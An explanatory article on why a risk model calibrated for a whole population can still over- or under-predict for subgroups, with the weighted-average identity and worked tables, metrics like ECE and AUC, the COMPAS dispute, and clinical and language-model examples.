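# Outcome rates by risk score and group: how to check whether a risk model is calibrated for everyone it scores

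## Risk scores, calibration and the plot by group

A risk score is a number from a statistical model that expresses how likely an event is for one person, such as a heart attack in the next ten years, a default on a loan, or a new arrest after release. Doctors, lenders and judges use such scores to decide whom to treat, fund or detain. This use is justified only if the scores agree with what later happens. To check this, the people who validate a model follow a set of scored people and count how many have the event. The share who do is the set's outcome rate. A model is calibrated if the outcome rate matches the predicted risk all along the scale, so that a tenth of the people with a predicted risk of 10 percent have the event, half of those with a predicted risk of 50 percent do, and so on.

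The usual calibration check pools the whole population, so a model can pass it even if its predictions are too low for women and too high for men, or too low at one hospital and too high at another. A per-group outcome-rate plot tests for this by showing the outcome rate at each score, with one curve per group on the same axes.

### From score to decision

A risk model uses a person's recorded features, such as age, blood pressure or earlier arrests, to calculate a score. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, treat that score as an approximation of the true risk, meaning the probability of the event among people who share those features. Some models give the score as a probability from 0 to 1, while others give only a rank. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend, gives scores from 1 to 10, and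 a 7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of reoffending. Finding the reoffending rate for each score requires following up the people who received it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016), in the *Washington Post*, reanalysed records of about 5,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that 22 percent of those with the lowest score reoffended, compared with 81 percent of those with the highest.

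The clinic treats, or the court detains, everyone whose score is at or above a threshold t. The right value of t depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that, in the simplest pretrial case, detention is worthwhile when the risk is at least the harm of detaining one person divided by the benefit of preventing one crime. If that benefit is twice the harm, the threshold is 0.5. A doctor who treats from 0.2 upward accepts four needless treatments for each useful one among patients with a score of 0.2. These calculations assume that the score equals the actual risk. If only 10 in every 100 patients with a score of 0.2 have the event, the doctor unintentionally accepts nine needless treatments for each useful one.

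### Calibration, overall and by group

Write S for the score, Y for the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not) and G for the group. A score on the probability scale is calibrated if

P(Y=1 | S=s) = s, for every score s.

In words: among people with a score of s, a share s have the event. The condition concerns sets of people and never one person. Suppose ten people have a score of 0.7 and seven of them have the event. The set is perfectly calibrated, although each single prediction missed by 0.3 or by 0.7, an unavoidable error that Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, illustrates with much the same numbers. Nor does the condition limit how the seven events fall between women and men. For that one needs the group version:

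P(Y=1 | S=s, G=g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, call this calibration within groups. They argue that if people from two groups have the same score but different outcome rates, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat them differently, which defeats the purpose of the score.

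A weaker property is easy to confuse with this one. Two groups have equal group curves if

P(Y=1 | S=s, G=g) is the same for all g, at every score s.

When the group curves are equal, the shared outcome rate at a score s need not equal s. If 30 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men with a predicted risk of 0.2 have the event, the curves are equal at that score, but the model under-predicts for both groups. Replacing each score with the outcome rate at that score makes the new scores calibrated in both groups. This does not work when the group curves differ, because people with the same old score receive the same new one, whichever group they are in. No relabelling that keeps distinct scores distinct can then be calibrated for both groups.

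On a 1-to-10 scale only equal group curves can be tested, since no probability equals 7.

Authors use different names for these properties. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" across the field. Corbett-Davies and Goel use "calibration" to mean equal group curves. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls the same property test fairness and adds "well-calibrated" in brackets; elsewhere it is called sufficiency. Even Kleinberg and colleagues, who define the strict version of calibration, later restate it as independence of outcome and group at a given score, which is a weaker condition.

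A score can have equal group curves and still rank everyone backwards. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a score equal to one minus the true risk, which puts the most dangerous defendants at the bottom. It fails the strict equation at every score except 0.5. It is safest to reserve "calibrated" for the equation with s on the right-hand side, and to ask any developer who reports that a model is "calibrated by race" which of the two properties they tested.

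### How to read the plot

The horizontal axis shows the score and the vertical axis shows the outcome rate. If the score is a probability, both axes run from 0 to 1, and prediction and outcome agree along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The pooled curve is a single line for the whole population. The plot by group has a separate line for each group, such as women and men, or different hospitals.

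A curve above the diagonal means under-prediction, meaning that more people had the event than the model predicted, and a curve below it means over-prediction. If the curve for women is at 0.30 where the score is 0.20, then 30 in every 100 women with that score had the event, ten more than predicted. The vertical distance between two group curves at one score is the outcome gap at that score. A plot of rank scores has no diagonal, so groups can be compared only by the outcome gap.

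The height of a group's curve at a given score is the outcome rate among members with that score, not the group's base rate, which is the outcome rate over all its members. Two groups can have identical curves but very different base rates if the members of one tend to have higher scores and so sit further to the right on the plot.

Every plotted calibration curve is an estimate. Few people share exactly the same predicted probability, so validators either group similar scores into bins and plot one point per bin, or fit a smooth line. Lane reserves "calibration curve" for the true relation between predicted probability and outcome rate, and calls the binned estimate a "reliability diagram", though many authors use the terms loosely.

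### Four levels of calibration

Medical statisticians often grade calibration by a four-level hierarchy that Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues proposed in 2016 in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*. A model that meets one level also meets all the levels below it.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall outcome rate. Weak calibration also requires that the predictions be neither too spread out nor too close together. The calibration intercept and slope are enough to check it. Standard logistic regression always achieves weak calibration on the data used to fit the model, no matter how badly the model misrepresents the shape of the relation between predictors and outcome. In one simulation with 10,000 patients, Van Calster and colleagues left a strong interaction between two predictors out of a model. The intercept and slope were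 perfect, but the flexible calibration curve still deviated from the diagonal.

Moderate calibration means that P(Y=1 | S=s) = s, which is what people usually mean by "calibration". Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of predictor values. To show the difference, Van Calster and colleagues simulated patients with four predictors of three values each, which makes 81 combinations, and tested a model with two coefficients set too high and two too low. The model's pooled calibration curve lay on the diagonal because the errors cancelled out at each level of predicted risk, but the outcome rates for individual combinations scattered around that line.

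They advise aiming for moderate calibration and giving up on strong calibration, which they call utopian. With 100 patients, many of the 81 combinations contained a single person, and even a model built on 10,000 patients and checked on another 10,000 did not put all 81 on the diagonal. They also prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model do no worse, on a standard measure of clinical benefit, than treating everyone or treating no one. This supports using the pooled curve, but the guarantee applies only to the population in which the model is calibrated, so it does not cover a group whose own curve lies off the diagonal.

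Group curves show whether a model is moderately calibrated within each group. Van Calster and colleagues place this check between moderate and strong calibration, and warn that as subgroups get finer, they soon become too small to give reliable results. They define strong calibration relative to the model's predictors, so a strongly calibrated model that includes sex is also calibrated for women and for men. COMPAS does not include race as a predictor, and in such a model people with identical predictor values may still have different outcome rates by race. Group curves for an omitted variable can therefore differ even when the model is strongly calibrated.

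### Summary measures

Validation reports usually condense the curve into a few numbers. The guide to the CalibrationCurves package on CRAN, the public archive of add-ons for the statistical language R, derives two of them from the model

logit P(Y=1 | S=s) = α + ζ · logit(s),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The calibration slope is ζ, with a target of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme: a model may predict a risk near 100 percent where the outcome rate is 75 percent, and near 0 where it is 25 percent, to take the figures in *Perioperative risk scores*, a review for anaesthetists. A slope above 1 means that they are too timid. For the calibration intercept one fixes ζ at 1 and estimates α again. The target is 0; a positive value means under-prediction on average and a negative value over-prediction. The sign is worth checking in any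 report. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, which compares intercepts and slopes by race, gender and hospital, describes a positive intercept as overestimation.

The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of events by the sum of the predicted probabilities. A ratio above 1 means under-prediction.

Expected calibration error (ECE), common in machine learning, sorts people into bins by score, takes the absolute distance between the mean prediction and the outcome rate in each bin, and averages these distances with weights for bin size:

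ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |outcome rate in bin b − mean prediction in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of people in bin b and N the total. Because the distances are absolute, the direction of the error is lost. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* reports an ECE of 0.099 for a logistic regression and 0.082 for a support vector machine, another type of classifier. The two look alike on that measure. Yet the regression has a slope of 0.65 and a negative intercept, so its predictions are too extreme and on average too high, whereas the other model has a slope of 1.49 and a positive intercept and errs the opposite way.

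The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the event received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC does not measure calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, validated on 2 million patients. The AUCs were nearly the same, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20 percent, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

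### From test bias to recidivism scores

The comparison by group is older than machine learning. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in American education and employment, testing companies had to ask whether their tests were fair. In *Test Bias*, a report for the Educational Testing Service, Cleary (1966) called a test biased for a subgroup if it led to "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for that subgroup's members. Cleary published the work in a journal two years later (Cleary, 1968). The method is the same as the plot by group, except that the vertical axis shows a mean college grade instead of an outcome rate, and a common regression line replaces the pooled curve.

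Cleary compared Black and white students at three integrated colleges. The regression lines did not differ significantly at the two eastern colleges, but they did at the southwestern one, where the SAT, the admissions test under study, over-predicted the grades of Black students. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) report in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, a history of the field, that larger studies later found over-prediction too. The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected at the time that the criterion relies on the assumption that the recorded outcome is a perfect and unbiased measure. Researchers proposed many rival definitions of fairness but found no way to choose among them, and the research nearly stopped after 1976.

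A dispute over COMPAS revived the subject. *Machine Bias*, published by the news organisation ProPublica in May 2016, examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County and two years of follow-up data. It argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants because its errors fell unequally. Northpointe, the developer, rejected this conclusion in *Response to ProPublica*, now on the website of its successor, equivant. The unequal errors supported ProPublica's case, but ProPublica also acknowledged a fact that supported Northpointe's: about 60 percent of the defendants whom the tool classed as higher risk reoffended, and the figure was the same for Black and white defendants.

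Chouldechova recognised the defence as an old criterion from educational testing and plotted the outcome rate for each group at all ten scores. The curves for Black and white defendants were close together. Corbett-Davies and Goel later split defendants from the same county by sex and found that the curves for men and women diverged.

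## Why the pooled curve can be right while the group curves are wrong

At every score, the pooled curve is a weighted average of the group curves, so it can lie exactly on the diagonal while one group's curve runs above it and another's below.

### The pooled rate as a weighted average

Suppose 1,000 people have a predicted risk of 0.10, with 900 in group A and 100 in group B. If 81 people in A and 19 in B have the event, the pooled outcome rate is 0.10 and the model looks perfectly calibrated at that score. But the outcome rate is 0.09 in A and 0.19 in B.

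The same count works for any score and any number of groups. Divide a group's events by the number of all people with score s, and the result is the group's share of those people times its own outcome rate. Adding up over the groups gives the pooled rate:

P(Y=1 | S=s) = Σ_g P(G=g | S=s) · P(Y=1 | S=s, G=g).

The identity holds whenever each person belongs to exactly one group. *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) uses it for models that are calibrated overall, where the left-hand side equals s.

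Here is the invented example with two more scores added.

| Score | Share of A | Outcome rate in A | Share of B | Outcome rate in B | Pooled outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.19 | 0.081 + 0.019 = 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.17 | 20% | 0.32 | 0.136 + 0.064 = 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 70% | 0.34 | 30% | 0.54 | 0.238 + 0.162 = 0.40 |

The pooled curve is on the diagonal at all three scores, but at each score the model over-predicts for group A and under-predicts for group B. The gap between the two groups' outcome rates grows from 0.10 to 0.15 to 0.20.

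The weights in the identity are the groups' shares among people with that score, which can be very different from their shares of the population. Suppose 6,000 people have a score of 0.10, 3,000 a score of 0.20 and 1,000 a score of 0.40. Group B then makes up 15 percent of the 10,000 people, but 30 percent of those with a score of 0.40. Someone who used 15 percent as Group B's weight at a score of 0.40 would get a pooled rate of 0.37 and wrongly conclude that the model over-predicts.

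Whether the pooled curve is calibrated therefore also depends on the mix of people being scored. If a clinic adopts the model and half of its patients with a score of 0.10 belong to group B, the pooled rate at that score will be 0.14, even if both group curves are exactly as in the table. The model would appear to have lost its calibration, although it is no better or worse for either group than before.

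### How the error divides between the groups

Call the outcome rate minus the score the group's error at that score, so that a positive error means under-prediction. Write d_A and d_B for the two errors and w_A and w_B for the two shares. If the pooled curve is calibrated, the weighted errors must add up to zero:

w_A · d_A + w_B · d_B = 0, and therefore d_B = −(w_A / w_B) · d_A.

When the pooled curve is right, the smaller group's error is the larger group's error times the ratio of the larger share to the smaller, with the opposite sign. At a score of 0.10, the ratio of A to B is 9 to 1, so an error of −0.01 in A goes with an error of +0.09 in B. At 0.20, the ratio is 4 to 1 and the errors are −0.03 and +0.12. At 0.40, the ratio is 7 to 3 and the errors are −0.06 and +0.14.

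Each group's error at a given score is the gap between the two groups' outcome rates times the other group's share of the people with that score. The smaller a group's share, the larger its error. A validator who checked only group A at a predicted risk of 0.10 would find an outcome rate of 0.09 and might reasonably call that good enough.

A calibrated pooled curve can hide even larger errors. If group A makes up 90% of the people who score 0.10 and group B makes up 10%, the pooled curve would still be calibrated at that score if nobody in A had the event and everybody in B did. The model would then under-predict B's rate by 0.90, but it can over-predict that rate by at most 0.10, because an outcome rate cannot fall below zero. At low scores, a calibrated pooled curve can therefore hide a lot of under-prediction in a small group but only a little over-prediction. This matters in a clinic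 because low scores lead doctors not to treat.

With three or more groups, the weighted errors still add up to zero, but the weights no longer determine the ratio of one group's error to another's. One group may be perfectly calibrated while the errors of two others offset each other. If any group's curve is above the diagonal at some score, at least one other group's curve must be below the diagonal there.

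### Hiding without cancellation

A small group's error can also go unnoticed when no other group's error offsets it, because the small group has little weight in the pooled rate. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated for A at a score of 0.10, but B still has an outcome rate of 0.19. The pooled rate is 0.109 if B makes up 10 percent of the people with that score, and 0.1009 if B makes up 1 percent. Both rates differ from the score, but hardly anyone would notice, because in a sample of 1,000 people with a true risk of 0.10, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 0.01.

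If the groups' errors cancel out, correcting only one group's scores pushes the pooled curve off the diagonal, and a developer who watches only that curve will think the correction made the model worse. The pooled curve instead moves slightly closer to the diagonal if the errors were hidden only because the corrected group is small.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) tests Laya, a language model that picks an answer from a list of options and gives it a probability. The groups are kinds of question, and the outcome is a correct answer. Laya's probabilities were too high by 0.22 on average on 270 questions with 12 options, and too low by 0.05 on 681 questions with three to five options. The errors partly cancelled and the larger group dominated the average, so the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.073, while the mean of the ECEs for the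 four kinds of question was 0.143.

Some of that difference is noise, because the mean weights every group of questions equally and one group has only 25 questions. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated model could reach an ECE of about 0.20 by chance. But the errors on the two large groups were bigger than chance would explain. When Khan and Misri tried to correct the model with one adjustment for all questions, the pooled ECE rose to 0.173 because the groups needed opposite corrections.

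The questions in that test were synthetic. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) also used synthetic data, in which over-confident and under-confident clusters likewise produced a pooled diagram that looked nearly calibrated. Such data show that the mechanism works, but finding out how often it occurs in models that doctors or courts use requires looking at documented cases.

### The implication runs one way

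If a model is calibrated for every group, it is calibrated for the whole population. The proof takes one line. When each group's outcome rate at s equals s, the identity becomes

P(Y=1 | S=s) = Σ_g P(G=g | S=s) · s = s,

because the shares add up to 1. A pooled curve that is off the diagonal therefore proves that at least one group's curve is off it too.

A calibrated pooled curve does not guarantee that the group curves are calibrated. At each score, pooled calibration only requires the groups' outcome rates, weighted by each group's share of people with that score, to average to the score. With two groups, a range of pairs works. For example, if 90% of the people who score 0.10 are in the first group, the groups' outcome rates could be 0.09 and 0.19, or 0.08 and 0.28.

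Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives a counterexample in which the hidden errors make decisions worse. The population has 50 men and 50 women, and the model gives only two scores:

| Score | Men | Outcome rate in men | Women | Outcome rate in women | Pooled outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

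The doctor treats everyone with a score of at least 0.5. This works well over the whole population, as Van Calster and colleagues' theorem about moderately calibrated models implies. But only four of the ten treated men have the event, which is too few to justify treatment at that threshold, so treating no men would have been better. Six of the ten untreated women have the event, so treating every woman would have been better. Although its pooled curve is perfect, the model does harm in both groups compared with a rule that needs no model.

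Even the order of the scores can be wrong within each group. Suppose that 20 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 belong to a high-risk group with an outcome rate of 0.90, and the rest belong to a low-risk group with a rate of 0.15. The pooled rate is 0.3. At a score of 0.7, the high-risk group makes up 80 percent and has a rate of 0.85, the low-risk group has a rate of 0.10, and the pooled rate is 0.7. The model is calibrated overall, yet in both groups the people with the higher score are less likely to have the event. The pooled rate rises with the score because people with the higher score are more likely to belong to the high-risk group. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole population reverses in every part of it. Okati and colleagues point out that an employer who shortlists candidates with such a model may reject the better-qualified members of a group and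 shortlist the others.

A calibrated pooled curve implies calibrated group curves only if the group curves are equal. The pooled curve is a weighted average of the group curves, so when they are equal, it matches them whatever the weights are. If it is on the diagonal, every group's curve is too. For a model that has passed the pooled check, testing whether the group curves are equal is therefore equivalent to testing whether the model is calibrated within groups.

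### Why ECE raises no alarm

In the example of groups A and B, the pooled ECE is exactly zero because each score forms its own bin and the mean prediction in each bin equals the outcome rate. The pooled calibration intercept is 0, and the slope and observed-to-expected ratio are both 1.

Although ECE uses absolute distances, it does not detect the errors of A and B here, because they cancel inside each bin before the absolute value is taken. Finer bins do not help, since both groups have people at exactly the same scores.

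Calculating ECE separately for each group reveals the problem. For the 10,000 people described above, it is 0.020 for A and 0.112 for B. The model predicts 168 more events than occur in A and 168 fewer than occur in B. B's ECE is higher because its error is spread over 1,500 people, while A's is spread over 8,500.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the confidence scores of language models, gives an extreme example. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer, 80 percent of the answers are correct, and all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but anyone who knows which questions require converting between minutes and hours can predict every failure.

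### Why AUC raises no alarm

Many validation reports give the AUC for each group rather than a calibration curve. The AUC within a group depends only on how the scores order that group's members, so any strictly increasing change to the scores, such as halving them all, leaves it unchanged.

With ties counted as half, the AUC is 0.64 within A and 0.65 within B, so the model ranks people about equally well in both groups. If we replace each score with the group's own outcome rate at that score, A's scores become 0.09, 0.17 and 0.34, and B's become 0.19, 0.32 and 0.54. The new scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the AUCs do not change. Within-group AUC can therefore detect the reversed order in the Simpson's paradox example, where it falls below 0.5, but not scores that are in the right order and at the wrong level.

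The AUC for the whole population does rise slightly with the repair, from 0.66 to 0.68, because it also counts pairs with one person from each group. The repair moves members of B with an old score of 0.10 above members of A with an old score of 0.20. But a validator who has only the 0.66 can't know that 0.68 was possible. The overall AUC is also not an average of the group values. *Predictive Bias and Calibration* (2026), a set of university lecture notes, includes COMPAS data in which the AUC is 0.719 for all defendants but 0.708 for Black, 0.683 for white and 0.641 for Hispanic defendants, the three largest groups.

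Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, criticise the usual within-group AUC for leaving out those mixed pairs. They propose a "group-level" AUC that counts every pair with at least one member in the group, and they tested it on PREVENT, an American equation for cardiovascular risk, using records of about 166,000 patients. The within-group AUCs were close together, at 0.772 for Black, 0.773 for white and 0.785 for Asian patients. The group-level AUCs, in the same order, were 0.790, 0.789 and 0.710. The group-level AUC therefore shows differences that the within-group AUC misses, but it does not replace group curves. It can differ between groups just because their base rates differ, even if the model is perfectly calibrated for each, and Wang and colleagues say that it does not capture calibration.

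### A controlled test

Dey and colleagues measured how often a statistical test detects errors that cancel out between subgroups. They simulated cases with a score of either 0.35 or 0.65 and assigned each case at random to one of two equally large subgroups. The true probability of the outcome was a fixed amount above the score in one subgroup and the same amount below it in the other. They then used two versions of the same test to check whether the average error was zero, one at each score and the other for each combination of score and subgroup. Both versions had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and they ran each simulation 2,000 times.

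With errors of 0.10 in each direction and 500 cases, the test by score and subgroup flagged the model in 97 percent of runs, while the test by score alone flagged it in 4.6 percent, no more often than it flagged a model without any error. Even with 2,000 cases and errors of 0.35, when the outcome rate at a score of 0.35 was 0 in one subgroup and 0.70 in the other, the test by score alone flagged the model in only 5 percent of runs.

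That test checks whether the score is calibrated overall. In these simulations it was, so the test correctly raised no alarm. A larger validation study makes the overall result more precise, but that result still doesn't show whether the score is calibrated within each group.

The simulation also made errors easier for the subgroup test to detect, since the subgroups were equally large and every case had the correct label. Small errors still required a lot of data. The test detected errors of 0.05 in 13 percent of runs with 100 cases, 44 percent with 500 and 98 percent with 2,000. Splitting the cases into subgroups can also make errors harder to detect. When Dey and colleagues distorted the scores in the same way for everyone, the test by score alone detected the distortion in 68 percent of runs with 500 cases, compared with 56 percent for the test that also used the subgroups.

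## Models that passed the pooled check and failed by group

Errors that cancel between groups also turn up in models built for clinics, sometimes in groups so large that chance is no explanation.

### Cardiovascular risk by age

The clearest case involves two scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, the Framingham score (an American equation from 1991) and QRISK2 (a British model built on general practice records). *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) reports how both performed in 1.1 million British women aged 35 to 74.

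The number of events predicted divided by the number that occurred was 1.01 for QRISK2 and 1.03 for Framingham. This is the inverse of the observed-to-expected ratio, so a value above 1 means over-prediction. A version of Framingham overestimated risk in the comparison described earlier, but Framingham's total for these women was almost exactly right. The calibration curves also looked good, though both models slightly over-predicted for the women with the highest scores, Framingham more so.

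But when the women were split into eight five-year age groups, Framingham predicted too many events at ages 40 to 64 and too few at ages 70 to 74. QRISK2 was accurate in every group.

The pooled curve did not reveal that Framingham under-predicted risk for women in their early seventies. These women tend to have high scores, so under-prediction among them should raise the upper end of the curve above the diagonal, but that end was slightly below it. Younger women with equally high scores probably had fewer events than predicted, and this over-prediction outweighed the under-prediction among older women. A doctor who relied on Framingham would have treated some women in their fifties whose risk was below the treatment threshold and not treated some women in their seventies whose risk was above it.

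A single ratio for each age group tests only mean calibration, the lowest of the four levels. Within an age group, QRISK2's predictions could still have been too high at some scores and too low at others.

Both models are old. British guidelines recommended QRISK2 until May 2023, according to *Prioritising cardiovascular disease risk assessment to high risk individuals*. NICE, which issues those guidelines, now recommends QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84 and warns that risk tools may underestimate risk in certain groups. *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* reports that QRISK3 under-predicted risk somewhat for younger women and over-predicted it for people with high scores. In the United States, the current standard is PREVENT, a set of equations that the American Heart Association introduced in 2023, as Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in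 *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*.

### From one clinic to the next

Groups can also be places. Riley and colleagues describe a model that Debray and colleagues developed to diagnose deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. It was tested on 10,014 patients from twelve studies, and 19 percent of the patients had a clot. Averaged over the studies, the expected-to-observed ratio was 1.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.32.

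That interval is for the average ratio. A clinic thinking of adopting the model needs a prediction interval, which shows how far its own ratio might be from that average. Here the 95 percent prediction interval for a new population ran from 0.38 to 2.72. In a clinic where 19 percent of patients have a clot, the model's mean prediction could then be as low as 7 percent or as high as 52 percent.

More studies would narrow the confidence interval, but the prediction interval would stay wide, because chance explained only about 3 percent of the variation between the studies' results and real differences between the studies explained the rest. The summary ratio averages over studies rather than patients, but it hides errors in the same way, because studies with too many predicted clots offset studies with too few. The model also ranked patients only moderately well, with a likely AUC of 0.64 to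 0.73 in a new population. Riley and colleagues report that the model was judged inadequate and needed recalibration or more predictors.

The Wells score, an older rule for the same condition, had different outcome rates in two groups of patients with the same score. Among the hospital outpatients its developers studied, 3 percent of those it classed as low risk had a clot. When Oudega and colleagues later applied it in primary care, 12 percent of the low-risk patients had one. Riley and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in which patients count as suspected cases. Doctors use the low-risk class to rule out a clot, so errors in this class are the most dangerous.

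### What rescaling leaves behind

When a model's pooled curve is off the diagonal, developers often rescale the model by applying one formula to every score. If that formula uses only the score, any gap between groups remains.

Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained a neural network to detect cardiovascular disease and rescaled its scores with Platt scaling, a standard method. On 15,000 test patients, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.74 percent and the reliability diagram followed the diagonal almost perfectly. But when they plotted the results by age, they found that the network was under-confident for younger patients, by more than five percentage points at some ages, and over-confident for older ones.

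In this study, confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its answer, whether "disease" or "no disease". When the network is under-confident, the patient's risk is lower than predicted if the answer is "no disease" and higher if it is "disease". So although the errors in confidence ran in opposite directions by age, we can't tell from them which patients had their risk of disease overstated.

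Kelly and Smyth also measure the error by age with a single number, calculated like the ECE but with bins of age instead of bins of score. The result was 2.04 percent, nearly three times the ordinary ECE. They prove that a yes-or-no classifier can have an ECE of practically zero and still have an average error of 25 percent when binned by some other variable. The reverse is also possible, so a check by age alone can't replace the check by score.

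Their second example shows how rescaling can hide errors by group from a pooled check. A network predicted from 1994 American census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before rescaling, the ECE and the error by age were both 20.67 percent. They were equal because the network was over-confident at every score and every age, so no errors cancelled out and both measures equalled the mean confidence minus the share of correct answers. The most effective of the standard rescaling methods cut the ECE to 1.65 percent, but the error by age fell only to 9.59 percent. The network was now over-confident for people aged 35 to 65 and under-confident for everyone else, and at the worst age it was off by 23 percentage points. A validator using only the pooled check would have rejected the original network and accepted the rescaled one.

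This does not happen with every variable. For a language model that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative, the same rescaling method left an ECE of 1.73 percent but an error by review length of only 0.37 percent.

### Ethnic groups

QMortality estimates the risk that a person aged 65 or over will die within a year. *Development and validation of QMortality risk prediction algorithm* (Hippisley-Cox and Coupland, 2017) tested it on 499,478 patients from 357 English general practices not used to build it. Predicted and observed risk agreed well from the lowest tenth of predicted risk to the highest. Agreement was also generally good within ethnic groups, but the model over-predicted deaths among Chinese women and under-predicted them among Black African women.

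Both errors may be due entirely to chance. The test data included only 907 Chinese and 2,196 Black African patients. At the average death rate in the data, about 41 per 1,000 a year, one would expect roughly 37 deaths among the Chinese patients and 90 among the Black African patients, and only some of these would be women. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland also point to the small numbers. But the two groups make up 0.2 and 0.4 percent of the patients, so the pooled curve would look just as good if both errors were real and large.

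QMortality includes ethnicity as a predictor. If everything else in the record is equal, it estimates the death rate of Chinese women at 0.53 times that of the reference group, and the death rate of Black African women at 0.68 times. If the errors are real, the figure for Chinese women is still too high and the figure for Black African women is too low. The model ranked patients about equally well in all ethnic groups, but that is not evidence of calibration.

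QRISK2 was accurate at every age but did worse when patients were grouped by ethnicity. *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease*, a study of a British cohort, gives ratios of predicted to observed risk of 0.73 for European women and 0.52 for South Asian women. The model predicted only about half the risk that South Asian women actually faced. Framingham's ratio for South Asian women was 0.43.

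Research on PREVENT suggests that the problem persists. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* discusses a validation by Mathew and colleagues in 2.5 million American veterans. They summarised calibration as a slope, but in this work a slope above 1 means that the model under-predicts risk, not that its predictions are too close to the average. The slope was 1.09 overall, which counts as good, and 1.29 for non-Hispanic Black veterans.

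*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* found better calibration, with slopes close to 1 in every racial and ethnic group in a cohort of more than 361,000 patients. Studies may disagree partly because they count outcomes differently. The common Kaplan–Meier method treats patients who die of something else as if they could still have a heart attack later. That inflates the observed risk, most of all in groups with many deaths from other causes, and can make a model appear to under-predict for those groups.

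How patients are grouped also matters, because a curve for all Asian patients is still a pooled curve and can hide differences among them. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* reports a measure of mean calibration with a target of 1. It was 0.84 for White patients and 1.18 for Asian patients, so the errors ran in opposite directions. Among Asian patients, it ranged from 1.04 for those of Southeast Asian origin to 1.39 for those of Korean origin.

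### Types of question

Laya, the language model from the previous section, also had a pooled diagram close to the diagonal, despite two errors. The more serious was over-confidence on questions with 12 options, where its mean confidence was 0.95 but only 72 percent of its answers were correct. The ECE on these questions was 0.225, while a perfectly calibrated model would rarely exceed 0.036 by chance. Laya was under-confident on questions with three to five options, but the ECE there was 0.054, barely above the corresponding limit of 0.052.

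Khan and Misri calculated how this would affect someone using the model. Suppose a program accepts Laya's answer when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the question to a person, and the aim is that no more than 10 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. With one cut-off for all questions, the program accepted 6.9 percent of the answers, and 13.0 percent of those were wrong. With a separate cut-off for each type of question, applied to the same confidences, it accepted 45.4 percent, of which 10.3 percent were wrong. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from another language model's label, so the figures may not carry over to questions that people have labelled.

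Laya's developers had given each type of question its own correction. The program divides the model's raw outputs by a stored number, the temperature, and a temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme. For questions with more than ten options, the stored temperature was 0.1, which the program raises to 0.5, the minimum it allows. Calibrating the model on the test data would have required a temperature of about 2.1.

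The question types also combine different groups, as the label "Asian" does in the PREVENT data. For questions with three to five options, Laya was under-confident by 0.22 on Japanese texts and over-confident by 0.15 on Arabic ones.

### A model that passed

Harris and colleagues fitted a risk model for adults who use cocaine or methamphetamine, a group neglected in existing cardiovascular models, to the records of 6,940 patients of a health system in Pennsylvania and neighbouring states. Within three years, 29.6 percent of the patients developed heart disease, heart failure or a disease of the brain's blood vessels such as stroke. The rate was 35.9 percent among Black patients and 20.7 percent among White patients, but the observed-to-expected ratio was 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients.

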